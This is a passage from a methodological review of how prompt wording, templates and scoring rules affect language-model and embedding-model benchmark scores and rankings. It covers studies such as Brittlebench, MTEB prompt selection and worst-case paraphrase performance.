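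*Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) measures how large this error can be. On 1,000 MMLU questions, a Qwen3-14B model scored 77.20% when it wrote out its answers. When Verma put the questions in the model's chat format and compared the probabilities of the answer letters at the first position, it scored 21.10%, worse than guessing. Likelihood scoring with a plain prompt and five solved examples gave 75.80%, so the low score came from combining likelihood scoring with the chat format. The gap between chat-format likelihood scoring and written answers was 12.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B and only 1.6 for Mistral-7B, so the same mistake would distort a comparison between models.

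Two studies from 2024 had already found problems with first-token scoring. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that it often gives a different answer from the one an instruction-tuned model goes on to write, and that it is more sensitive to the prompt's format than the written answer is. *Look at the Text* (2024) found written answers more robust than first-token answers, except with one model whose first token usually matched its written answer.

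Fixed rules for reading written answers can fail too. Verma had Qwen3-8B answer the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K once, then marked the same saved responses with three rules. Taking the last number in each response gave a score of 90.37%, and taking the number after a special marker gave 87.87%. A looser search for phrases such as "answer is" gave 54.59%, because it sometimes picked up a number from the middle of the working. A template that leads a model to end its responses differently could therefore change its score by a similar amount even if its answers stayed the same.

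Limiting the reply's length has a similar effect. The same model scored 51.55% on GSM8K with a limit of 256 tokens and 93.18% with 1,024. Under a tight limit, a template that encourages longer working would therefore look worse than one that encourages a short answer.

Models also differ in how well their answers suit a given scoring rule. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) tested 36 open models on 15 tasks and asked all of them to finish with "Final answer:" and the answer. They scored the answers with fixed rules and with a judge model, which agreed with human annotators 97.5% of the time. On multiple-choice tests, Qwen-3 32B's accuracy was 23.8 points lower under the rules than under the judge, and it ranked about 18 places lower, while Gemma-3 4B ranked about 6 places higher. Most of Qwen's losses occurred when the program compared the answer it had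 extracted with the correct one. The study used one prompt format, so it doesn't measure prompt sensitivity. But if models' answers suit a rule to such different degrees, a template that changes the form of those answers can easily change the models' ranking.

### Twelve templates and a judge

Hua and colleagues tested seven models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2-7B, Gemma-2-9B, Ministral-8B, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. With GPT-4o's help, they wrote 12 templates for each of six benchmarks. On three multiple-choice benchmarks (ARC-Challenge, OpenbookQA and GPQA-Diamond), they compared likelihood scoring with scoring by a judge model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. They gave the judge the question, the correct answer and the model's full response.

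On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2's accuracy under likelihood scoring ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When the judge scored the answers, accuracy averaged 90%, with a standard deviation of half a point. Gemma-2 evidently answered most questions correctly whichever template it received.

The rankings became steadier too. The table shows the average Spearman correlation between the rankings from each pair of templates.

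| Benchmark | Likelihood scoring, four open models | Judge, same four models | Judge, all seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

The second and third columns give the fairer comparison. Adding the three commercial models raises the correlation partly because they are stronger than the open ones. On ARC-Challenge, for example, all three averaged above 93% and no open model averaged above 91%, so the commercial models would rank above the open ones under almost any template.

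Among the four open models, a correlation of 0.50 on GPQA-Diamond still means that the order often changed, but this may not indicate much sensitivity. With four models, swapping two adjacent models lowers a perfect correlation to 0.8, and on a test of only 198 questions, a few answers can reorder models of similar ability.

The other benchmarks require written answers. For NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, the usual rule measures how many words a response shares with the correct answer, so "Fifty years" gets half marks if the correct answer is "50 years". Replacing this rule with the judge raised the rank correlation from 0.59 to 0.87. This comparison isolates the effect of scoring better than the multiple-choice one, because both methods scored the same kind of output. In the multiple-choice comparison, likelihood scoring used probabilities while the judge used finished text.

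On MATH, a set of competition problems, scoring with a judge instead of fixed rules made almost no difference. The rank correlation was 0.96 with both. The rules simplify algebraic expressions and check whether two forms are equal. Rules can therefore be as stable as a judge if they recognise equivalent answers, which is easier in mathematics than in a reading test, where nobody can list every acceptable phrase in advance.

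Likelihood scoring can also be the more stable method, as Seleznyov and colleagues found for all eight of their open models. Their formats differed in punctuation and spacing, while Hua and colleagues' templates also differed in the form of reply required. The choice of scoring method seems to matter less than whether it suits the form of the reply.

Two older models gave similar results. Llama-2-7B-Chat's standard deviation fell from 14.1 points to 1.8 under the judge, and its mean rose from 37% to 56%. The standard deviation for the first version of Mistral-7B-Instruct fell from 3.9 points to 1.0. If sensitivity had fallen only because newer models are more robust, these older ones should have stayed sensitive under the judge. Their results make it more likely that marking inflated the effects reported in 2023, although Hua and colleagues didn't re-mark the outputs from any of those studies.

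A judge that scores too leniently could hide real differences, or a judge could add its own sensitivity to wording, which *JudgeSense* was built to measure. Using GPT-4o-mini as the judge on ARC-Challenge gave almost the same rank correlation (0.96 instead of 0.95), but the evidence from people is stronger.

### What the human markers found

Three students marked answers to 50 questions from each benchmark. For each question they saw one model's answers under all 12 templates, which came to 10,800 judgments. Cohen's kappa between their majority verdict and the judge's was 0.92 overall. It was lowest, at 0.67, on NarrativeQA, where the students also disagreed most with one another. The judge was therefore a good substitute for a person on most of these benchmarks.

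The students' marks also show how often the template decided whether an individual answer was right:

| Benchmark | Model | Questions with the same verdict under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 88% |
| ARC-Challenge | Gemma-2 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | Gemma-2 | 80% |
| MATH | GPT-4.1-mini | 68% |
| NarrativeQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 66% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Gemma-2 | 52% |

Hua and colleagues conclude from these figures that templates have minimal impact on correctness. That is reasonable for SimpleQA and ARC-Challenge, but on nearly half of the GPQA-Diamond questions, Gemma-2 was right under some templates and wrong under others. The scoring can't explain this, because people read the answers.

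Agreement across 12 templates is a strict test, since one different answer fails it. Gemma-2 is also a small model and the science questions are very hard, so it probably guessed often, and any change to a prompt may change a guess. On MATH, the solved examples varied along with the template, so the wording may not have caused all the changes there.

### Splitting the variance

Romanou and colleagues measure such changes in individual answers directly. They start with a table of right and wrong answers, with one row per question and one column per version of the prompt, and divide its variance into two parts:

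$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}_P[Y \mid D]\big)}_{\text{item difficulty}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_D\big[\mathrm{Var}_P(Y \mid D)\big]}_{\text{prompt effect}}$$

$Y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, $D$ is the question, and $P$ is the version of the prompt. The first part is the variance of the questions' average scores, which is large if some questions are consistently easy and others consistently hard. The second part is the average variance within a question, which is large if the model answers the same question correctly with one version of the prompt and incorrectly with another.

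Take two questions with four wordings each:

| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Question 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

1. Six of the eight answers are right, so the overall average is 0.75 and the total variance is 0.75 × 0.25, or 0.1875.
2. The two questions' averages, 1.0 and 0.5, each differ from 0.75 by 0.25. Squaring this gives an item part of 0.0625.
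3. The variance within question 1 is 0, and within question 2 it is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. Their average, 0.125, is the prompt part.

The two parts add up to 0.1875. The prompt part is two-thirds of the total, and Romanou and colleagues call this share the brittleness score.

A benchmark score can be stable even when the brittleness score is high. Suppose the model answered question 1 correctly only under wordings 3 and 4. Every wording would then score 50%, so the spread would be zero. But both questions would average 0.5, so the item part would be zero and the brittleness score would be 100%. Messing's much lower figure of 2.7% for the prompt's share on MMLU describes the variance of the average score, in which such opposite changes cancel out.

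The study covers Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and six open models from the Qwen 3 and Llama 3 families. On six multiple-choice benchmarks, the prompt accounted for roughly half of the variance for most of the open models and a little over a quarter for the two commercial ones.

Hua and colleagues' human marks allow a rough comparison on the same scale. They report Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement among several raters, with the 12 templates in the role of the raters. For right-or-wrong marks and $n$ templates, the brittleness score equals

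$$(1-\kappa)\,\frac{n-1}{n}$$

Kappa was between 0.67 and 0.79 on the six benchmarks, which gives brittleness scores of about 19% to 30%. The studies used different models and changed the prompts in different ways, and 50 questions per benchmark is a small sample. But even with human marking, the brittleness scores in the paper that attributes the sensitivity to marking are not far from those of Brittlebench's commercial models.

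These shares don't measure the effect of prompts alone. Romanou and colleagues ran each version of each question once, so any variation between runs of the same prompt counts as a prompt effect. They therefore treat the prompt part as an upper bound. The problem may be substantial even at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most probable token. Messing cites earlier work in which differences in computing infrastructure alone produced standard deviations of up to nine points in accuracy at that setting. Running every prompt several times would separate variation between runs from the effect of the prompt. For ordinary benchmarks, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates variance between questions from variance between repeated answers to the same question.

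The score also depends on which changes the researchers include, since harsher ones would raise it. It is also likely to be high where models guess. The prompt part made up over half of the variance on MMLU and GPQA. Romanou and colleagues suggest that models now know about the same amount of what these tests cover, so they differ mainly in robustness. Guessing seems a better explanation for GPQA, where Llama-3.3-70B scored only 38% in Lior and colleagues' tests.

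### Paraphrases and damaged text

The 15 changes in Brittlebench fall into four groups. The first damages words or spacing, for example by adding typing errors, deleting function words such as "of", or inserting runs of extra spaces. The second adds spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at both ends of the text. The third adds material such as a persona or an emotional appeal, and the fourth consists of paraphrases by GPT-4o. The table shows how many points each model lost under the worst change in each group, averaged over the six benchmarks.

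| Type of change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5, minimal reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged words or spacing | 6.49 | 9.32 |
| Characters added at both ends | 1.87 | 0.77 |
| Added material | 1.56 | 4.75 |
| Paraphrase | 0.38 | 5.66 |

Rewording a question barely lowered Opus 4.5's score in Brittlebench, which agrees with Hua and colleagues' finding that changing the template made little difference to their models' average scores when a judge did the scoring. None of the open models in Brittlebench lost much more than a point from the worst paraphrase. The large losses came from damaged text, which Hua and colleagues didn't test.

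Opus 4.5's loss of 6.49 points came from severely damaged text, in which every character had a 10% chance of being followed by one to ten inserted spaces, even in the middle of a word. Typing errors lowered its score by 4.28 points, but few people make as many as this test introduced. Each word had a 50% chance of being altered, as did each character within an altered word. Adding spaces around punctuation lowered Opus 4.5's score by only 0.19 points.

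Romanou and colleagues checked that the damaged questions were still answerable. GPT-5 with more reasoning judged 2,400 of them and found that only five had lost crucial information. It agreed with three experts 94% of the time. The sample covered typing errors, deleted words, and merged and split words, but not the runs of spaces that hurt Opus 4.5 most. A question can also become harder for both people and models to read while remaining answerable.

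GPT-5's results fit less well with Hua and colleagues' conclusion, since paraphrases lowered its score by 5.66 points. GPT-5 scored 74.0% on the original questions and between 73.2% and 74.8% with characters added at the ends. It scored between 68.3% and 70.4% under each of ten other changes, which ranged from spaces around punctuation to complete paraphrases. Such different changes would not normally have such similar effects, however. Some difference between batches of runs, unrelated to the wording, could have lowered all ten scores. Repeating the original questions alongside the changed ones would settle this. The size of the paraphrase loss is also very uncertain, with a 95% interval of 0.7 to 12.4 points, compared with 0 to 1.5 for Opus 4.5.

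Minimal reasoning is also an unusual way to use GPT-5, although many evaluators choose it to save money. Romanou and colleagues tested Opus 4.5 with and without step-by-step reasoning. Under three kinds of damage, it lost an average of 2.38 points with reasoning and 2.79 without, a statistically significant but small difference.

### Marking in Brittlebench

Brittlebench doesn't answer Hua and colleagues' objection, because it scores multiple-choice answers with a fixed rule. The model has to put its chosen letter inside an answer tag, and a program reads only the tag's contents. If a change to the prompt makes a model leave out the tag, a right answer apparently counts as wrong.

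This must have happened often with the weakest model. With solved examples in the prompt, Llama-3.1-8B scored 33.1% on the original questions, 12.8% with added line breaks and 10.7% with added quotation marks. Guessing would score roughly 20% to 25%. A model confused by quotation marks that still chose a letter should not score so far below chance, so many of its answers were probably unreadable.

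Opus 4.5's results allow a rough check, because Romanou and colleagues' analysis of step-by-step reasoning left out questions for which the program couldn't extract an answer. In that analysis, typing errors, deleted words and runs of spaces lowered the model's score by 2.79 points without reasoning. In the main results, the same three kinds of damage lowered it by an average of 5.1 points. Unreadable answers may explain part of the difference, though the comparison isn't exact because the reasoning analysis pools all questions and MMLU has far more of them than the other benchmarks. But a loss of over 2 points remained when unreadable answers were excluded, so scoring doesn't seem to explain everything.

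The same doubt applies to GSM8K, where adding characters at both ends lowered the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model's score from 65.1% to 20.5%. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model scored 93% on the same problems in Verma's test, which suggests that Romanou and colleagues' set-up was failing to count many right answers even before the characters were added. They attribute the drop to unstable reasoning.

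The clearest failures that marking can't explain come from HumanEval, a test of programming. Damaging the words of the prompt lowered the same Qwen model's score from 37.2% to 0.9% and Llama-3.3-70B's from 47.6% to 1.8%. The models copied the damage into their programs, writing `numbe r` for `number`, for example, and the programs didn't run, so no fair marker would accept them. But the change affected the code itself, where a space inside a name is an error, so it is debatable whether the task stayed the same.

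### The changed rankings

Romanou and colleagues report that a single change to the prompt altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. This figure excludes Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. It counts any change in the ranking, including two adjacent models swapping places, which would leave a Spearman correlation of 0.94 with the original ranking.

The average correlations, which are more informative, were between 0.84 and 0.89 for paraphrases without solved examples, but only 0.67 for added quotation marks and 0.63 for added line breaks. With solved examples, they rose to about 0.92 for paraphrases and 0.74 for the other two. Added quotation marks and line breaks, which changed the rankings most, also pushed Llama-3.1-8B below chance, so unreadable answers may explain many of the changed rankings as well. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues' results show that a fixed scoring rule can change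 how models rank even when the prompt stays the same.

### Evidence from inside the models and from judged tasks

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, looked for sensitivity in how 50 open models process a question. They hid different combinations of the question's words, recorded how likely the model was to produce the correct answer, and calculated how much each combination contributed to that likelihood. They then repeated the measurements after a small change to the template, such as writing "ANSWERS" instead of "Answers". Even when the model's final answer stayed the same, most of the important contributions reversed direction, more than doubled or fell by more than half. Sensitivity was lower in larger models, in instruction-tuned models, and when the prompt included solved examples.

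So the template does affect what happens inside a model. But the calculation uses the probability of the correct next token, which gives it the same weakness as first-token scoring. The internal change also wouldn't matter to a person who gets the same answer with either template.

Judged tasks with no correct answer are a different kind of test, because their scoring doesn't depend on matching a fixed answer format. In *AlienBench* (Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen, 2026), ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, described creatures from other planets. Three judge models counted how many of ten features, such as the way a creature moves, differed in kind from those of Earth animals. The judges agreed closely, but the rank correlation between prompt wordings ranged from 0.58 to 0.97, with a median of 0.75.

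Longer descriptions mention more features and so tend to score higher, but models respond differently to a request for length. Asking for "full detail" raised Grok 4.7's score from 4.56 to 6.79 but lowered Llama 4 Maverick's from 3.99 to 3.54. That request isn't a neutral rewording, and some of the variation in rankings is due to chance because each average covers only 30 descriptions. Still, the results suggest that using judges won't make every ranking stable, especially for open-ended tasks where wording can change how much a model writes.

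For questions with correct answers, neither of the two main studies ran the experiment that would best separate the model's sensitivity from the effects of scoring and chance. Hua and colleagues tested small or inexpensive models from 2025 and earlier on intact text, and included no reasoning models. Romanou and colleagues tested stronger models on damaged text, but with one run per prompt and one marking rule. An evaluator could run the original, paraphrased and damaged questions several times each, then mark the same saved answers with both the tag rule and a judge. Differences between repeated runs would measure chance, and differences between the two sets of marks would measure the effect of the rule. Any remaining difference between prompt versions would be the model's own sensitivity.

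## Choosing the favourable prompt on an embedding leaderboard, 2026

An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with related meanings get similar vectors. It doesn't write an answer that could be marked incorrectly, so if a reworded prompt changes its score, the wording has changed the vectors.

Search tools use these models to find relevant passages by comparing the query's vector with each document's vector. They measure similarity as the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 when both point the same way. In an example from *Training with Prompts*, part of the documentation for the Sentence Transformers software library, the query "What are Pandas?" has a similarity of 0.76 to a sentence about the pandas programming library, 0.76 to one about the bears and 0.47 to one about koalas.

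The query in that example has a prompt in front of it: "Represent this sentence for searching relevant passages:". Su, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *One Embedder, Any Task*, trained a model called INSTRUCTOR to take such an instruction with every text. If $I_x$ and $I_y$ are the instructions for texts $x$ and $y$, $\oplus$ joins two texts, and $E$ is the model, the similarity is

$$s(x,y) = \cos\big(E(I_x \oplus x),\; E(I_y \oplus y)\big)$$

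The instruction specifies which kind of similarity matters. In a search, the question "Who sings the song 'Love Story'?" should be close to a passage about the singer, but when the task is to sort questions by topic, it should be close to other questions about music. However, the model processes the instruction together with the text, so rewording it can change the vector even if the purpose stays the same.

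### Who sets the prompt

The Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB) has a public leaderboard that ranks embedding models on search, classification and other tasks. MTEB tests each model with one prompt per task, either the benchmark's own or one from the contributor who submits the model. Contributors can write prompts into the model's configuration, as MTEB's *Adding a Model* explains, and can set a separate one for a single dataset. The submission checklist covers whether the model loads and is public, and whether the contributor has reproduced an earlier result. It has no item on how the contributor chose the prompts or how many they tried.

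This freedom is justified because some models need particular prompts and may do worse without them. MTEB's *defining the model* gives the multilingual E5 models as an example. A single compulsory prompt would favour the models that happened to be trained on it.

### About 40 prompts for each task

In *One prompt is not enough*, Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026) tested how much the choice of prompt matters for six open models with at most 0.6 billion parameters: Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, KaLM, multilingual-e5-large, and the small, base and large versions of BGE. The 11 English tasks covered search, classification, clustering and rating how similar two texts are.

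Three language models each wrote 15 prompts per task. After the researchers removed near-duplicates, 38 to 45 prompts per task remained, 453 in total, averaging about eight words each. One researcher read 100 of them and judged them all acceptable. To check further, the researchers wrote ten prompts per task themselves and ran them on the BGE models. In most cases the scores were distributed similarly to those from the machine-written prompts.

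To compare tasks with different scoring scales, they used the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the scores divided by their mean:

$$CV = \frac{\sigma}{\mu}$$

If a model averages 70 across the prompts with a standard deviation of 2.8, its coefficient of variation is 4%. The models' median coefficients were between 2% and 6%, so the prompt made a modest difference on a typical task, but the BGE models' coefficients reached 30% to 45% on individual tasks.

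A low mean also raises the coefficient, so the extremes probably come from tasks where some prompts failed almost completely. On Touché, a search for arguments about controversial questions, bge-small scored 0.576 out of 1 with its default prompt and 0.009 with its worst, which included the full title of the Touché contest task. A long prompt in front of a short query may cause a small model to produce similar embeddings for all the queries.

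Few users would write some of the other prompts. One begins "eng text for clustering of 25 sets, each with 10-50 classes", which reads like part of the dataset's description. Another is "Text pair similarity assessment:", although an embedding model processes one text at a time and can't assess a pair. On STS14, a sentence similarity test, bge-large scored 0.582 with that prompt and 0.828 with its default. The check of 100 prompts was evidently lenient, and the full range of scores is probably wider than a sensible user would see.

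### Three simulated leaderboards

Kostiuk and Enevoldsen then simulated how choosing prompts strategically would affect the ranking. They ranked the six models by Borda count, which gives a model one point on each task for every model it beats. With the default prompts, KaLM and Qwen3 took the first two places, e5 came third, and the BGE models took the last three.

In the first simulation, one model gets its best prompt on every task and the others keep their defaults. A single contributor could do this on the real leaderboard. According to the paper's main text, bge-large rises from fifth to third and overtakes e5.

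The paper's appendix gives a weaker result, from repeating the ranking 1,000 times with random resamples of the tasks and prompts. The table shows each model's average rank.

| Model | Defaults for all | Its best prompts, defaults for the rest | Its best prompts, worst for the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| KaLM | 1.46 | 1.46 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.54 | 1.54 | 1.00 |
| multilingual-e5-large | 3.01 | 3.01 | 1.01 |
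| bge-large | 4.05 | 3.90 | 1.06 |
| bge-base | 5.35 | 4.38 | 1.14 |
| bge-small | 5.58 | 4.24 | 1.17 |

In the appendix's resampled results, bge-large starts in about fourth place, hardly moves, and stays behind e5 on average. The paper doesn't explain the difference. Resampling leaves out any given prompt about a third of the time, so the appendix may slightly understate the gain from choosing the best prompt. Even so, the jump to third place looks unreliable. The two smaller BGE models gained more, about one place each, while the top three models gained nothing. One contributor's choice of prompts could therefore reorder the bottom half of this small leaderboard, but probably wouldn't change the leader.

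In the second simulation, one model gets its best prompts and all the others get their worst. Every model can then reach first place, even bge-small, which starts last. This is an upper bound on how far the choice of prompts can move a model. It doesn't describe real submissions, because contributors set the prompts only for their own model. Most of the effect also comes from the competitors' worst prompts, including the ones that bring a BGE model's score close to zero. Something similar could still happen outside the leaderboard, since a company that announces a new model may run all the rival models itself and choose their prompts too.

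The third simulation, which gives the models random prompts, is the most relevant to somebody choosing a model, who has no reason to favour any of them. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen present its results only as a chart and describe the trends as similar to the earlier ones.

### Selective reporting without intent

In statistics, p-hacking means trying several analyses of the same data and reporting the one that gives the desired result. A researcher who tests 20 independent hypotheses, all false, at the usual 5% threshold has a 64% chance of at least one "significant" finding. Readers who see only that finding can't tell that it was the best of 20. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen argue that a leaderboard score with an undisclosed choice of prompt has the same problem, and call the practice prompt hacking. Prompt hacking doesn't change the model or break any submission rule.

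People can also choose a favourable prompt without intending to deceive. During development, they try a few prompts, keep the one that works best and report its score. Each step is reasonable, but the published score is the highest of several, and readers will probably take it for a typical result. Kosch (2025) makes the same point in *Prompt-Hacking* about researchers who use language models to analyse data and may adjust their prompts, without realising it, until the output supports their hypothesis.

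The analogy with p-hacking is limited because a p-hacked finding is often false, while anyone who uses the same model, prompt and test can reproduce the leaderboard score. But it may be misleading to compare that score with other models' scores, or to expect the model to do as well with another prompt.

As evidence that this already happens, Kostiuk and Enevoldsen show that most of the models' reported scores tend to be higher than the median score of the new prompts. On STS14 and a similar test, STS15, the default prompt was the best one for all six models. But there are innocent explanations. A model may have been trained on its default prompt, and instruction-tuned language models tend to do better with instructions from their training. The awkward machine-written prompts also lower the median.

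The default prompts show little sign of tuning. Qwen3, KaLM and e5 have nearly the same ones, such as "Retrieve text based on user query." The BGE models use their search prompt on all 11 tasks, even for classifying the sentiment of tweets, where it was the worst prompt for bge-base. On STS22, which compares news articles, it was the worst for all three BGE models, and bge-base scored 0.466 with it and 0.678 with its best prompt. A contributor tuning prompts for the leaderboard would surely have replaced the search prompt on these tasks. The study therefore gives better evidence that prompt hacking is possible on MTEB than that contributors are doing it.

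### When tuning is fair

A contributor could reply that users tune their prompts too, so a score with a tuned prompt shows what they can expect. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen partly accept this, noting that a developer who tries even a few prompts can gain up to 10 percentage points at almost no cost. Mizrahi and colleagues proposed the maximum score across prompts as a metric for such developers.

This defence works only under three conditions. First, all the models need a similar amount of tuning, or the ranking will partly reflect how hard each contributor tried. Second, the contributor has to choose the prompt on different data from the test. Otherwise some of the gain is luck, and the score is no longer zero-shot under the rule that kept the T0 team from picking its best templates. Third, users need their own labelled examples for tuning, but a company that wants to search its internal documents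 often has no list of queries with the correct results.

Changing a prompt that goes only in front of queries takes almost no extra computation. If the prompt also goes in front of documents, tuning it means recomputing every stored vector after each change.

A score from a tuned prompt is legitimate if the leaderboard labels it as tuned and shows the default-prompt score beside it. MTEB lists both kinds of score in a single column.

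### Possible remedies

Kostiuk and Enevoldsen recommend that benchmarks run several prompts per task and report the distribution of scores. This is the most direct solution, and it takes little compute for models this small. The main difficulty is deciding who writes the prompts. A fixed public set would soon end up in training data, and a set as uneven as the one in this study would penalise models for failing on prompts nobody uses. For models that need a particular prompt, the benchmark would also have to report the default score.

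Scoring models on several prompts would also reward developers for making them less sensitive to wording. In 2022, Su and colleagues wrote five paraphrased instructions for each of their test datasets and compared the best results with the worst. The gap was much larger when they trained the model without 300 datasets that had varied instructions. Scores for the later models in Kostiuk and Enevoldsen's study still varied with the prompt.

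Preregistration, the usual safeguard against p-hacking, requires researchers to publish their plan before they see the data. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), a study of text labelling with language models, recommends registering every configuration in advance and reporting all the results. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) argues that traditional preregistration can't protect analyses that use language models. Preregistration is harder to enforce on a leaderboard with public test data than in an ordinary experiment, because a contributor could run 40 prompts in private and then register the best one. To prevent this, contributors would have to fix their prompts before the benchmark releases a new dataset.

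Another option is to fix the wording in advance instead of letting the user write it. Akram, Sturua and colleagues (2026), in *jina-embeddings-v5-text*, describe models with four settings: retrieval, similarity, clustering and classification. The user picks one, and the software adds either "Query:" or "Document:" to the text. The larger of the two models averages 71.7 on MTEB's English tasks. Its maker, Jina AI, describes this as part of the best results for a multilingual model with under a billion parameters. A model with fixed prefixes can therefore score highly, but a user can't ask it to group reviews by mood instead of by product. Su and colleagues found that INSTRUCTOR did better as its instructions became more detailed, so some of the control the user gives up may be useful.

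In *PTEB*, Frank and Afli (2025) change the test texts instead of the prompt. The language model Gemma 3 27B rewrites the texts for each run, so the model being tested can't benefit from having seen the exact wording. They tested models on 20 datasets in 25 languages, with six runs each. Scores fell on 18 of the datasets. The average drop was 2.72 points over seven types of English task and 1.21 points over six datasets that include other languages. The largest drop was 10.47 points, on the similarity test STS12.

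Frank and Afli suggest that embedding models, especially strong ones, may rely on particular words in the familiar tests. Changes of meaning could also explain part of the drop in scores. In a similarity test, the correct score was set for the original pair of sentences, so a loose rewording of either sentence can make it wrong. People rated 400 rewordings in eight languages for similarity to the original. The average was 4.05 out of 5, but 13% of the Hausa pairs got a 0. Nobody rated the rewordings in English, the language where scores fell most. The five models ranked in the same order by English average before and after the rewording.

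Rewriting takes about 0.27 seconds per text, which is fine for short tests, but a search collection of a million documents would take about 75 hours per run on the same set-up. PTEB also doesn't prevent prompt hacking, because a contributor could still choose a favourable instruction to put in front of the reworded texts.

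## Rewording the question instead of the template, 2026

Using several templates changes only the text that a test's questions share. Each question keeps its original wording, even across 100 templates. But users write the whole request themselves. One might ask "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?" and another "*Middlemarch* is by which author?", and a model could answer one correctly and the other incorrectly.

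### The worst of eleven wordings

Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, reworded whole requests instead of templates. They note that real requests rarely separate a general instruction from a specific input, and that someone with only one question has no labelled examples to help find a better prompt.

They took a small subset of AlpacaEval's instructions, had GPT-4 write ten paraphrases of each, and revised these by hand. GPT-4 Turbo, acting as judge, then estimated how likely each model's response was to beat GPT-4 Turbo's own. For each instruction, they recorded the average, lowest and highest scores across the original and its ten paraphrases, then averaged each of these three figures over all the instructions. The table shows three of the seven models, with scores in percent.

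| Model | Original wording | Average | Worst | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 17.5 | 20.0 | 5.4 | 39.9 |
| Gemma-1.1-7B | 29.6 | 31.0 | 8.7 | 62.4 |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 32.2 | 29.2 | 9.4 | 54.9 |

Different wordings mostly hurt different models. The seven models' rankings of the wordings agreed weakly, with an average Kendall's W of 0.24. The models couldn't reliably predict the effect either. When the researchers showed Llama-2-70B the best and worst wording of a request and asked which would lead it to a better response, it chose correctly 59% of the time.

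Chance lowers the worst score, just as it raises the maximum across templates, so the worst score overstates the effect of wording. It also falls as wordings are added. Llama-2-70B's worst score was 21.0 with two wordings, 14.0 with five and 9.4 with eleven, and the eleventh still lowered it by about half a point.

Newer models do better but still fail on some rewordings. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write paraphrases that keep a question's meaning but cause errors. They tested these on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Of the questions each model answered correctly in the original wording, GPT-5 got 14.6% wrong under at least one of five paraphrases, and Qwen2.5-3B got 87% wrong.

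Both figures are probably too high. Some of the original right answers will have been lucky guesses, which the model might also have missed on a second try with the same wording. The paraphraser was also rewarded when a judge model accepted a paraphrase as equivalent and the answer was wrong, so a paraphrase that subtly changed the question would have been rewarded if the judge failed to detect the change.

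### Accessibility

In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues measure how often a model succeeds across many wordings of each question. They call this the question's accessibility:

$$A_q = \Pr_{f \sim D_q}(\text{the model answers wording } f \text{ correctly})$$

Here $D_q$ is the distribution of reasonable ways to word question $q$. This distribution is unknown, so accessibility is estimated as the share of available wordings that the model answers correctly. A model that is right on six of eight wordings has an estimated accessibility of 0.75. A question is called reliable for a model if the model answers every tested wording correctly, brittle if it answers only some correctly, and absent if it answers none correctly.

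Two further measures describe what happens over $k$ independently chosen wordings. Access@k is the probability of at least one right answer, and Reliable@k is the probability that all $k$ are right, both averaged over the questions:

$$\text{Access@}k = \mathbb{E}_q\big[1-(1-A_q)^k\big] \qquad \text{Reliable@}k = \mathbb{E}_q\big[A_q^k\big]$$

Access@k suits a programmer whose tests catch any faulty attempt, and Reliable@k suits a system that passes on every answer unchecked.

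Suppose Model C answers every question correctly with probability 0.6, while Model D always answers 60% of the questions correctly and never the rest.

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Mean accessibility | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Access@2 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| Reliable@2 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Access@5 | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| Reliable@5 | 0.08 | 0.60 |

For Model C, Access@5 is $1 - 0.4^5$ and Reliable@5 is $0.6^5$. The models would have the same average score over any number of wordings, but C is far better for the programmer and D is far better for the unchecked system.

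The reason is that $A^k$ curves upward, so a set of questions with accessibilities near 0 and 1 has a higher Reliable@k than a set with the same mean but accessibilities in the middle. Access@k curves the other way. Faghih and colleagues prove a general version for two models with equal mean accessibility. For each model, they plot the share of questions whose accessibility is at least $\tau$, for $\tau$ from 0 to 1. If the two curves cross exactly once, the model with more extreme accessibilities does at least as well on Reliable@k, and no better on Access@k, for every $k$.

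With few wordings per question, raising the estimated accessibility to the fifth power would overestimate Reliable@5 on average. They count combinations instead. If a model is right on $c$ of $m$ wordings, its estimate for that question is the share of all groups of $k$ wordings in which every answer is right:

$$\frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}$$

A model that is right on five of seven wordings gets 1/21, or about 0.05, for Reliable@5, whereas $(5/7)^5$ is 0.19.

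### Six benchmarks and their rewordings

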